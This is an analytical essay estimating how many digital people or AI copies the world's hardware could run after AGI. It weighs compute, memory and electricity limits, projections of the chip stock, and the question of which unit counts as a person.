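All these figures assume that the computer can store what it needs and fetch it without delay. Carlsmith states this assumption and warns that FLOP/s is often not what limits brain models in practice. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights for his simulation of a network the size of a human brain. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the wiring at every time step.

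If each weight takes one byte, in line with Carlsmith's guess that eight bits of precision would be enough, the weights of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, not counting the data on which neurons each synapse connects. Nvidia's B200, one of the leading AI chips of 2025, performs up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, enough to run four people by Carlsmith's benchmark. But it has slightly less than 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one person's synapses would take more than 500 chips, and perhaps more than 5,000. A population estimate for uploads based on FLOP/s alone could therefore be thousands of times too high.

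Those 500 chips would have far more processing power than one upload needs at human speed. Their owner could use some of the spare power to run the upload faster, as long as the chips could exchange spikes quickly enough. A shortage of memory therefore favours a few fast uploads over many at human speed. Copies of the same person could share one set of stored weights at first, but each copy would need space of its own as learning changed its synapses.

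Copies of an AI model share memory more easily because conversations usually leave the parameters unchanged. At one byte per parameter, Llama-3 405B fits on three B200 chips, and all the copies running on them can use the same parameters.

Sharing also greatly reduces the hardware each copy needs. To write each token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. A single conversation at 100 tokens a second requires reading about 40 terabytes a second, which takes about five B200s, although the arithmetic uses less than 2% of one chip's peak speed. Operators therefore run many conversations together, so that each read serves all of them. The benchmark of 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is realistic only for minds that run in large groups on one shared model. If each digital person learned by changing its own parameters, as people change their own synapses, each could need far more hardware.

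Present models mostly avoid this by keeping their memories outside the parameters. During a conversation, the computer stores intermediate results for every token in the context, which is the text so far. For Llama-3 405B, these take up about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision. A context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, fills roughly 66 gigabytes, or a third of a B200's memory, and each mind needs its own stored results. Long contexts also slow the model down, because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. At 128,000 tokens, this adds about 10¹² FLOP per token, more than the 8.1 × 10¹¹ from the 2-FLOP rule.

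A mind that took in 100 tokens a second would fill that context in about 21 minutes. A digital person with years of memories would therefore need another way to keep them, such as written summaries, a searchable database or parameters that change with experience. The first two need little computing, but it is questionable whether someone who has to look up her own past in a database remembers it as a person does.

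### Gains in efficiency

The computing needed to run an artificial mind is likely to fall as software improves. Shiller notes that small models have become much more capable without major changes in architecture, because developers have found ways to get more out of the same hardware. This is why he considers a model as small as Llama-2 7B a possible benchmark for future minds. As an illustration, if the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a mind that needed 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s when AGI arrived would need about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s five years later, and the same chips could run 32 times as many minds. Some published measures of progress can't be used to estimate this rate directly, because they track the computing needed to train a model, and training a model of the same size with less computing doesn't reduce the computing needed to run it.

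These gains do not automatically apply to uploads. Developers can replace an AI model with a smaller one that answers just as well, even if it works differently inside, but engineers making an upload are trying to preserve the particular way the brain works. Some savings would carry over, such as skipping idle synapses or using lower precision. Others would require neuroscientists to show that a biological process has no effect on the person's thoughts or character, and improving language models would not by itself provide that evidence.

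Forecasters can easily count such gains twice. Some analysts describe better software as an increase in "effective" computing power, as if the world had acquired more chips. In the worked example, 10²¹ FLOP/s runs one million people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If better software cuts the requirement per person tenfold, to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the population rises to ten million. Increasing the hardware figure tenfold instead gives the same result, but a forecaster who makes both adjustments gets 100 million, which is ten times too many.

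Mismatched numerical precision can cause a similar mistake. A B200 performs 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, four times its 16-bit speed. If a forecaster measures the hardware stock at the 4-bit speed but uses a benchmark that assumes 16-bit arithmetic, the population estimate will be four times too high. Chips also rarely reach their advertised peak, and Carlsmith leaves such losses out of his estimate, so a forecaster has to lower the stock or raise the benchmark to account for them.

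His figure also assumes the right software, so software progress would justify lowering it only if AI systems became more efficient than the brain.

### Whether ability is the right thing to measure

These estimates may not measure what makes someone a person. Carlsmith deliberately defines his tasks by their inputs and outputs, and leaves open whether a system that performs them would be conscious or matter morally. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might match every human ability and feel nothing. If so, we still wouldn't know how much computing a mind that can be harmed needs.

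For uploads, the best argument that consciousness needs no separate benchmark is Karnofsky's, about replacing neurons one at a time. If the argument is sound, a simulation that reproduces the signals between a person's neurons also reproduces their experience. But experience might depend on processes that barely affect those signals, such as chemistry inside the cells. Reproducing experience would then take closer to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

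That argument hardly applies to AI models, but some theories tie consciousness to how a system organises information, which might not require much computing. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever enters a small shared store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes. Adding such a store to a large model might take little extra computing.

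Companies might still have no reason to build conscious systems. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on the subject, acknowledges that the designs needed for consciousness may have little commercial value. But it notes that some influential AI researchers are already pursuing designs with features such as a global workspace to make their systems more capable.

Mice provide some further evidence that experience can require little computing. Most people accept that a mouse can suffer, and by Shiller's method its brain performs roughly 10¹² FLOP/s, less than the smaller Llama model uses at 100 tokens a second. This does not show that the Llama model suffers, since it is organised quite differently, and a digital mouse would not be a digital person. But it suggests that a system already able to do human work would not need much more computing to feel something.

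The Metaculus question is conditional on digital people existing five years after AGI, and their existence would itself be evidence that a digital person needs relatively little computing. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a digital person needs 10¹⁴ or 10²² FLOP/s. She gives digital people a 50% chance of existing by then at the lower requirement and a 1% chance at the higher one. Once she assumes that they do exist, the probability of the lower requirement rises from 50% to 98%. She should therefore use a lower benchmark for the Metaculus question than for an unconditional estimate of how much computing a digital person needs.

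## How much hardware would exist

At a fixed compute benchmark, twice as many chips can run twice as many digital people. Forecasters estimate the hardware stock by multiplying the number of AI chips sold each year by the speed of each chip, then adding up the years whose chips are still in service:

**hardware stock = sum over all years of (chips sold × speed per chip × fraction still in service)**

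### The stock in 2025 and 2026

Chip makers rarely publish exact sales. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates them from revenue, prices and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

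According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. The 20 million sold could therefore perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s in total at 8 bits, or 2 × 10²² at 16 bits.

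Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025. Growth at Li's rate would bring that to about 31 million a year later, or 3.1 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits, about a third of the 10²³ FLOP/s in the earlier worked example. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites represent 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a higher total of 44 million. But Liang's 12 million includes sites still under construction, so 44 million overstates what is running.

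Shiller starts from a much lower figure for 2025, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. Nvidia had announced sales of 3.5 million Blackwell-generation chips. Shiller assumes that these made up 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia accounts for 80% of the world's, so yearly world output would equal 5 or 6 million Blackwell chips. His figure matches 5.8 million chips running at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the 16-bit speed of a B200, though he does not state a numerical precision.

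Epoch's 4 × 10²² is three times Shiller's figure because it is measured at 8 bits, which doubles the number, and includes chips from earlier years, which raises it by another half. Shiller counts only one year's output, and notes that his starting figure leaves out the earlier build-up. For that year, the two sources agree almost exactly, since Epoch's totals imply sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits.

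Advertised speeds can introduce another factor of two, because Nvidia also quotes speeds for a mode in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Shiller's table of chip speeds uses these doubled figures, and the 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s often given for a B200 at 16 bits is also doubled. Epoch uses the ordinary speeds, and the comparisons below use ordinary 16-bit speeds.

Chip lifetimes matter little while sales grow this fast, because chips sold in 2025 made up about two-thirds of the total at the end of that year. They would matter much more if growth stopped. Shiller assumes that top chips last five to eight years and that about a third of the old ones go out of use each year after that. At constant output, the stock would then settle at seven or eight times yearly production. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years. If every chip lasted four years, the stock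 would settle at about half of Shiller's level.

### Shiller's five scenarios

Shiller projects the stock of hardware to 2050 under five sets of assumptions about how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars' worth of hardware the industry can produce.

| Scenario | Computing per dollar | Production | 2030 (FLOP/s) | 2035 (FLOP/s) | 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | No change | No change | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
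| Rather conservative | Doubles in 5 years, then once more in 10 | 3× within 5 years | 2.7 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | Doubles 3 times in 8 years, then once more in 5 | 10× by 2032 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rather optimistic | Doubles 6 times in 15 years | 25× within 10 years | 7.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Highly optimistic | Doubles 4 times in 6 years, then 5 times in 10 | 50× over the same 16 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

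The stock of chips grows even in the first scenario, because each year's chips are added to those already in service. In 2030, the highest figure is about 14 times the lowest. The ratio rises to about 270 in 2035 and about 30,000 in 2050.

Some of the later figures are higher than the stated assumptions imply. In the moderate scenario, a dollar eventually buys 16 times as much computing and production is 10 times as high. The stock should therefore level off at 160 times that of the highly conservative scenario, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but the table has twice that. This discrepancy is small compared with the differences between scenarios. Shiller describes the scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out sudden breakthroughs and any help that AI gives to chip design.

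### How the early years compare with 2026

The moderate scenario assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year at first, which matches the historical trend. But it also assumes that production grows by only about 39% a year, while the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Actual output is therefore ahead of the scenario. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that it grew about sixfold in 2023.

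Spending is also well ahead of Shiller's moderate scenario, in which chip spending reaches $1 trillion in 2032. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will invest $1.019 trillion in AI in 2026, including buildings and power equipment as well as chips, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026*. If half of that buys chips, chip spending is already halfway to the 2032 figure. His starting point of about $100 billion for 2025 was probably too low, since working back from 2026 at 70% growth gives about $300 billion.

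In a rough projection, the amount of hardware depends heavily on spending after 2026. Sales in the first half of 2026 came to about 11 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing, they might reach 30 million for the full year, which would bring the total to 50 million by the end of 2026. The table adds later sales to that total, assuming that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year and that no chips are retired.

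| AI investment after 2026 | Investment in 2030 | H100-equivalents by end of 2030 | Stock (FLOP/s, 16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2026 level | $1 trillion | 290 million | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Grows 70% in 2027, then stays level | $1.7 trillion | 460 million | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Grows 70% every year | $8.4 trillion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The stock in 2030 would slightly exceed Shiller's rather conservative scenario even if investment never rose again, and would exceed his highly optimistic one if the recent trend continued. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, which is what the middle row implies for that date. The highly conservative scenario now looks very unlikely, because the chips sold by the end of 2027 would probably exceed its total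 for 2030.

### Capital, factories and memory

To reach the last row of the projection, AI companies would have to invest about 8% of today's world output in a single year. In 2026 they are investing almost 1%, which Epoch AI notes already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Five of those companies were on course to be spending more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once they do, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and investors have to believe that the revenue will come.

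So far, demand has given companies reason to keep buying AI chips. The price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If demand fell, companies would buy new chips more slowly, but the chips already installed would remain and might become cheaper to use for running digital people.

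Factory capacity also limits growth. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and they bring in about a third of its revenue (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If TSMC switched all its other production lines to AI chips, it could roughly triple their output without building new factories. This is a generous upper limit, because many of those lines use older processes and the makers of phones and computers would bid to keep theirs. Tripling output would match the production increase in the rather conservative scenario, but the tenfold increase in the moderate one would need new factories, which take years to build. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

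Each leading AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A memory shortage can limit the number of finished chips even when factories could make more processors.

Memory also affects how many AI agents the world's chips can run. In Li's analysis, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that the measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a long stored context. By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has the capacity of eight H200s, because it has more memory and faster connections. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch expects slower growth from here, since Nvidia's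 next generation improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. Still, the number of language-model minds that the world's chips can run has probably grown faster than the chips' arithmetic speed.

Memory would limit the number of uploads much more. Leading chips have roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory per H100-equivalent of speed, so the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 hold about 3 exabytes. One person's synaptic weights fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, so all the world's AI chips together could hold between 3,000 and 30,000 uploads. The same chips could run 31 million uploads if speed were the only limit, at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person. Engineers could store the weights in slower, cheaper memory, but the uploads would then probably run more slowly.

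### Electricity

Shiller estimates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ FLOP/s at current efficiency. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so 1% is 300 terawatt-hours, or a continuous 34 gigawatts. Nvidia's Blackwell B100 chip draws 700 watts and provides 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty-four gigawatts could run about 49 million of these chips, which would provide about 9 × 10²² FLOP/s in total.

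As Shiller acknowledges, this ignores cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's chip database, a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, which reduces the result to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The overhead may be larger. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports estimates from Stanford University's AI Index that AI data centres were using 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8.

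Drawing 29.6 gigawatts for a year would use about 260 terawatt-hours, nearly 0.9% of world electricity. The real figure is lower if the centres don't always run at full power, but AI has reached or come close to the 1% in Shiller's calculation. All data centres, including those for ordinary computing, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*.

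Further growth depends on more efficient chips as well as more power. Shiller estimates that energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. If the average chip in service in 2030 does three times as much computation per watt as a B100, the moderate scenario's 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s would take about 160 gigawatts, or almost 5% of today's world electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* describes a scenario in which data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI. AI's share, about 1.5%, would support only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is less than in the rather conservative scenario.

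Other forecasts are higher. A report by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that AI power capacity in the United States alone could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Running that capacity continuously would use about 1.5% of today's world electricity, as much as AI uses worldwide in the lower scenario.

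The cost of electricity is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 1% of world electricity costs about $60 billion a year, which is small compared with $1 trillion of investment. Delivering it to the right places is harder. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that some data centre equipment depends on inputs from a few producers, notably in China. It also notes that an AI data centre's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which makes it difficult for a power grid to supply.

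### What AGI would change

AGI could speed up chip design almost at once, since engineers do that work on computers. But an advanced chip takes months to manufacture, and the first batches often reveal faults. Shiller argues that AGI would not immediately remove infrastructure and supply chain limits, so his estimates for 2030 might remain reasonably reliable even if AGI arrived in 2027.

Five years allow more time to build hardware, and some people expect an industrial explosion, in which AI systems and robots build factories, power plants and more robots. In today's economy, a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AGI can do the office work and robots the physical work, the size of the human population no longer limits growth. An industrial base that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years.

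The profits from digital workers could pay for the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, and at 16-bit precision the chip roughly meets Carlsmith's benchmark for one person. If it could run one digital worker worth $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself in three months, or in six if the building and power equipment doubled the cost. Epoch AI thinks that computing at the leading AI companies could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth, as it would in an industrial explosion. But wages would fall as the number of digital workers rose, so the first million chips would each earn far more than the billionth.

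But many of the steps in expanding chip production have to happen in order. Builders have to finish a factory before installing its machines, and operators then have to tune them before most of the chips work. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from a single Dutch company, ASML, which would need to expand first. Robots may not be ready either. Shiller expects robotics to remain somewhat limited for most of the decade to 2035, though he doesn't assume AGI will be working on it.

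Timing matters as much as the eventual size of the expansion. Suppose chip output was steady before AGI, and the stock of chips equalled eight years of production. If new factories raise output tenfold from the start of the fourth year, the stock's computing power after five years is just over three times what it would otherwise have been. If AGI instead designs a chip ten times as fast, and existing factories switch to it after 18 months, the stock's computing power is about five times as large. Assuming a tenfold improvement is ambitious, since it equals roughly nine years of progress at the usual 30% a year, but it requires no new factories.

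New factories are therefore likely to add less hardware within five years than better designs and the conversion of existing production lines, which together could plausibly raise the stock several-fold above the trend. A 32-fold increase would require the doubling to begin almost as soon as AGI arrived, which is hard to reconcile with three-year construction projects unless robots can shorten them drastically. The argument for an explosion is much stronger over ten or fifteen years, because the new factories would have time to help build the next ones.

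### The effect of the AGI date

The table uses Shiller's figures to compare the stock five years after AGI if AGI comes in 2030 and if it comes in 2040.

| Scenario | AGI in 2030: stock in 2035 (FLOP/s) | AGI in 2040: stock in 2045 (FLOP/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ | None |
| Rather conservative | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.3× |
| Moderate | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2× |
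| Rather optimistic | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 18× |
| Highly optimistic | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 87× |

A few years' difference in when AGI arrives can matter as much as a decade's if the hardware stock is growing quickly at the time. The Metaculus median forecasts are late 2032 for weakly general AI and late 2035 for the first general system. If the stock in the moderate scenario grows at a steady rate between 2030 and 2035, it is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at the earlier date and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at the later one. That is nearly a fivefold difference, slightly more than the difference between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2040 in the same scenario.

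The date of AGI is also related to the growth of hardware, because companies have improved AI largely by using more computing power. AGI by 2030 is more likely if investment keeps rising, so a forecaster who assumes early AGI should give less weight to the conservative hardware scenarios. AGI in 2040 fits more easily with a slowdown in the late 2020s, which would offset some of the hardware growth from the extra ten years.

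Digital people might also arrive well after AGI. If the first one came four years later, much of the hardware in these tables would already exist, a situation called a compute overhang. The population could then grow as fast as chip owners were willing to switch their chips from other work, without waiting for new ones to be made.

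## From running copies to a count of persons

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when an AGI finishes training, its developer will already have a cluster of chips that could run many copies at once. The number of copies can be found with a short calculation, but it is harder to say how many digital people they amount to, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at the same time.

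### How many copies the training cluster could run

A model needs about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token it learns from. Two of these go into processing the token, as in ordinary use, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, and dividing this by the training time in seconds gives the cluster's speed in FLOP/s. Each running copy needs 2 × parameters × tokens per second. Dividing the cluster's speed by what one copy needs gives:

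**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training seconds × tokens per second per copy)**

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the same cluster could generate about 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days. A copy running at 10 tokens a second would generate about 78 million tokens in that time, so the cluster could run about 580,000 copies.

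The number of parameters doesn't affect how many copies the training cluster can run. A model with ten times as many parameters needs a cluster ten times as fast to train in the same period, but each copy also needs ten times as much computing power to run.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a calculation of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Will Taylor and a LessWrong user called cash describe it in *Counting AGIs*, which they posted in November 2024 as a project for a BlueDot Impact course. Davidson assumed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training over 115 days, 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and 10 tokens a second per copy, and got 300,000 copies. The post prints the rule for training with a 2 instead of the 6, but Davidson's figures fit the 6. They imply 10 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 302,000 copies. He also assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters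 and ten times the data of its predecessor, and got 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The increase comes entirely from the extra data.

### Where the formula fails

Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, and the formula doesn't account for this. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumed that chips reach about 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running models. If they reach 40% in training, the 580,000 copies in the example fall to between 72,000 and 430,000. Running the model with lower-precision numbers than the developer used in training would offset part of this reduction.

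Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, makes training tokens a poor guide to the size of the cluster. Suppose the developer uses the same chips for 90 days of training on text and then 90 days of reinforcement learning. The cluster can still run 580,000 copies, but someone who enters 15 trillion tokens and 180 days into the formula gets only 290,000. Estimating the cluster's speed from its chips is safer.

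The parameters also no longer cancel if the developer uses the large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well. If the smaller model has a tenth of the parameters, the same cluster can run ten times as many copies.

The figure of 10 tokens a second may be the weakest input. An AI system that reasons at length might need 1,000 tokens a second to keep up with a person, and the cluster could then run only 5,800 copies. Taylor and cash consider cases in which an AGI needs up to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work. Long reasoning could bring AGI sooner, because a less capable model can compensate by thinking longer, but fewer copies could run at first.

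Memory limits can reduce the number further. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined speed of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits and roughly 2 exabytes of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes from memory each second. Suppose all these chips ran copies of Llama-3 405B at 10 tokens a second, with each copy using a full context of 128,000 tokens.

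| Limit | What each copy needs | Copies the world's AI chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.1 billion |
| Reading from memory | 0.66 terabytes a second | 106 million |
| Space in memory | 66 gigabytes | 30 million |

An estimate from arithmetic alone would be almost 40 times too high in this case. Shorter contexts and newer models that store less for each token would narrow the gap. The gap also depends on the mix of chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation provided about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents with long contexts in mid-2026, but only 50% of its peak arithmetic speed.

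### Compute overhang

The cluster that trained the first AGI would make up only part of the compute overhang, because other companies own most of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A developer that could rent chips from everyone else could run several times as many copies as on its own cluster alone.

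Those chips would already be in use, however. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how spare chip-making capacity sped up the current AI boom. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch quickly to AI chips. By the second quarter of 2026, that spare capacity had turned into a shortage. If AGI arrives during a shortage, its copies will have to displace other paying uses of the same chips. Copies that do valuable work could probably outbid most of those uses within months, but digital people who earn nothing would have to wait for someone to pay for them.

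The overhang could also start small and grow without any new chips. The first AGI might need so many tokens that its developer could run only 5,800 copies, as in the earlier example. But Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the same cluster could run about 75,000 equally capable copies a year later. This estimate is probably too high, since part of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't let an existing cluster run more copies. The trend, which would multiply the number of copies by about 370,000 over five years, is also unlikely to last.

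Uploads don't need a training cluster, so their overhang would consist entirely of chips bought for other purposes. It would also be much smaller if memory is the limit, because all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could together hold only 3,000 to 30,000 uploads.

### Published estimates

Using Ajeya Cotra's work on training requirements, Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that the computation needed to train a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If the training took only 90 days, the same cluster could run about four times as many copies at once.

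*Counting AGIs* collects three other estimates, one of them Davidson's. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested that AI companies could run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after reaching AGI. He assumed that the cost per token stays roughly constant as models improve, and that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size he expected by about 2027.

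The table shows Taylor and cash's own estimates for an AGI trained in 2030, assuming developers can do about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days by then. All the estimates except the third use Davidson's figure for one human's speed, 10 words (13.3 tokens) a second.

| Assumed cost of running the AGI | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training computation | 7,800 |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |
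| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain | 22 million |
| 100 times GPT-4's cost per token, on 102 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |

The formula gives the lowest figure, 7,800 copies, for a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was in 2020. An AGI trained on so little data would need about 10¹⁷ parameters to use up the assumed computation, and nobody would build it that way. The highest figure requires a model that needs no more computation to run than GPT-4, although its developer used 9,000 times as much to train it. That would take either about 9,000 times as much data or very large gains in efficiency. If developers instead increase data and parameters together, at Davidson's 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 21 million copies, close to the two middle estimates. All these figures depend on the projected size of the training run.

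Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off gives a far larger figure of 3 trillion AGIs working on software research. It assumes that training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, that each copy runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and that the world does 10³⁷ FLOP in the year AGI arrives. That would require about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s of hardware, roughly 100 times as much as Shiller's highest projection for 2050. The 3 trillion figure is therefore barely relevant if AGI arrives in the next decade.

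Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could have deployed in 2025 on tasks that its models could already do. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, and combined this with usage figures to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. It converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks that take a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives roughly 100,000.

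More recent work counts agents by the memory they need. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million copies of a leading model running at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The estimate covers chips worldwide rather than one company's, and Epoch AI does not claim that an agent does as much work as a person.

These estimates are hard to compare because they use different speeds for one human. Davidson allows 800 tokens a minute, Epoch AI about 500 and Aschenbrenner 100, so the same hardware counts as eight times as many humans by Aschenbrenner's standard as by Davidson's. Counts based on token traffic can also mislead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, the seven-day average in August 2026 was 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans, but more than 85% of the agents'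 tokens came from stored text they were rereading, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Treating all of the agents' tokens as new thought would overstate the number of agents at work more than sixfold.

A count of digital workers also differs from a count of persons. Epoch AI counts eight hours of work a day as one digital worker, so a copy that thinks at human speed around the clock counts as three. Seven million workers could therefore be 2.3 million copies, and whether each copy is a person is a separate question.

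### Who to count when one model holds a thousand conversations

Suppose a company runs one model on one cluster. The cluster holds ten complete sets of the model's parameters, each on its own group of chips, and each group handles 100 conversations at once. The conversations are with 250 virtual friends. Each friend has its own name, personality and memory file, and is talking to four users. Suppose also that this system has whatever moral value requires.

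| Unit | Number of persons | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | The company introduces a second model |
| Running instance | 10 | Engineers rearrange the chips |
| Conversation | 1,000 | Users begin or end a chat |
| Lasting character | 250 | The company creates or deletes a friend |

A model's parameters hold the skills and values that all its conversations share, which is a reason to count each model as one person. But the parameters are a file, and no conversation has access to the others. If one conversation were distressing and another pleasant at the same moment, a single person would have to be both distressed and content without being aware of the conflict. Identical twins share a genome and are still two people. If models were the right unit, there might be only a few dozen digital people worldwide five years after AGI, regardless of how many chips companies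 had bought.

Running instances have a definite physical location, which matters to anyone who thinks that experience depends on what the chips are physically doing. But engineers change the number of instances for reasons unrelated to the minds involved. If the company installed chips with more memory and served all the users from five sets of parameters, the count of persons would halve, though no friend would have forgotten or lost anything. The system can also move a conversation from one group of chips to another between two words.

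Each conversation has its own stored results, which carry everything that has happened in it so far, so conversations are the closest match to separate streams of thought. The objection to counting each one as a person is that most are very short. If a user closed a chat and opened a new one with the same AI friend, one person would die and another would be born. An agent that handed parts of a task to 20 assistants for a minute would create 20 people who lasted only that long.

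Lasting characters fit the everyday idea of a person better, since each has memories and a personality that persist for months. But each friend in the example is having four conversations at once, and none can draw on the others until the memory file changes. Humans don't do this, so ordinary ideas about persons give little guidance. The friend could be counted as one person with four streams of thought, or as four people who share a name and a memory file.

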